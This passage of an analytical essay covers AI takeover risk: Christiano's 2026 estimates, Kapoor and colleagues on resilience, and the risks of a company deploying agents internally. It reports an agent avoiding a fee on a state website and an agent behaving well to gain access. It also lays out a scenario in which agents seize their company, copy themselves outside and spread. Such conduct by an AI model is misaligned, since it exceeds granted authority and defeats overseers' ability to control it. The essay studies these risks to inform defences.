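They have since put more weight on AI's potential. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, but in their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and his colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer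 can check and open-ended tasks such as research.

They call resilience the most neglected defence, and want it to become central because they expect capable models to remain widely available. Against cyberattacks, for example, it could mean prompt patching and backups that attackers cannot reach. Resilience helps most with failures that society survives, but it could also raise the threshold, because a system must be more capable to seize control of computers and institutions that are harder to take over. People would then have longer to learn from weaker systems.

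### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, soon after joining the board of OpenAI's foundation. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies developed AI as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*).

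In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance that, if development did not slow, superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) would arrive within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These are one expert's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

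His reasons apply to every step of the loop after a system is put into use. Companies' methods of assessing risk may be too immature to detect a problem. If a company does detect one and holds the model back, the model may leak or a foreign government may steal it, and the company cannot roll back a stolen copy. He also thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, which may be too fast for repairs. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay described the general problem in control engineering terms, saying that operators lose control of a system when it drifts off course faster than they can correct it.

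Christiano said that "our brakes are not good enough" and that companies should slow down until they have better ones. By this he means not training bigger and smarter models for now, and he wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms "right now", Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He still thinks developers can learn by experiment, and he expects better training tasks and grading to help for the next few generations of models, but he does not give any single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

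Christiano also notes that a slowdown is difficult because each company can say that if it stops, another will continue, and governments can say the same about other countries. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide more time, but criticise people who rely on it as the main defence. The two proposals are compatible, since extra time is most useful if society uses it to improve its defences.

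### What do the 2026 incidents support?

The incidents of 2026 were survivable and led to fixes, as Christiano predicted in 2022. Anthropic found faults in its training and tests, and OpenAI withheld a model.

But pre-release tests had not predicted the incidents. Several happened during tests meant to measure danger, and Anthropic took about two months to correct its first diagnosis. If a system made its first serious failure permanent, a correct diagnosis two months later would be useless.

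Anthropic chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 over the slightly better-behaved one, which is a small example of Christiano's point that a company can succeed without fixing the underlying problem.

Survival so far is not strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he also expects people to survive the failures of weaker systems. Better evidence would come from checking whether repairs to one model still work in later, more capable ones. Anthropic's simulations provide a short record, and the results are mixed because newer models clearly improved on only one of the two tests. Developers would have more reason to expect repairs to work in the next model if they had kept working through several large increases in capability, and in tests that models could not recognise as tests. If each new model needed its own repairs, developers would have to expect that the first model above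 the threshold would need them too.

### When the first users are inside the company

A system could cross the threshold during trials by the company's own staff, before any customer has used it. For ordinary software this is the safest stage of a rollout, because a faulty program can affect only a few employees. But an AI agent inside its maker's company may write the code that trains and monitors other models, so having few users does not limit the harm it can do, just as Slammer needed only one infected machine to start spreading.

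Internal use can harm outsiders who are not in any canary group. When Claude avoided the fee on a Georgia state website during an internal project, the state had not agreed to join a trial, and nobody was watching the website for signs of failure.

The scenario Christiano described to Patel begins at the same stage. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises it as a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident. A group of agents working inside an AI company gains control of the company, copies itself to outside computers and spreads through the internet's infrastructure. Customers would have had no chance to report an early failure. The scenario requires agents far more capable than any in the published incidents, but delaying a public release would not prevent it.

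In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research warned that outsiders might know little about how companies use their most capable models internally. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. These summaries give officials some information, but the companies still assess the risks themselves.

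A company can also expand an agent's permissions in stages, rather than its user base. It might first let the agent read code, then propose changes that a person reviews, and later run programs with access to the internet. This limits the damage from carelessness at each stage, but an agent that behaves well to gain more access would pass every stage. Some limits therefore need to hold whatever the agent's goals are, such as keeping the model's weights and the controls for its monitors on machines the agent cannot reach. These limits also slow the research that the company wants the agent to do.
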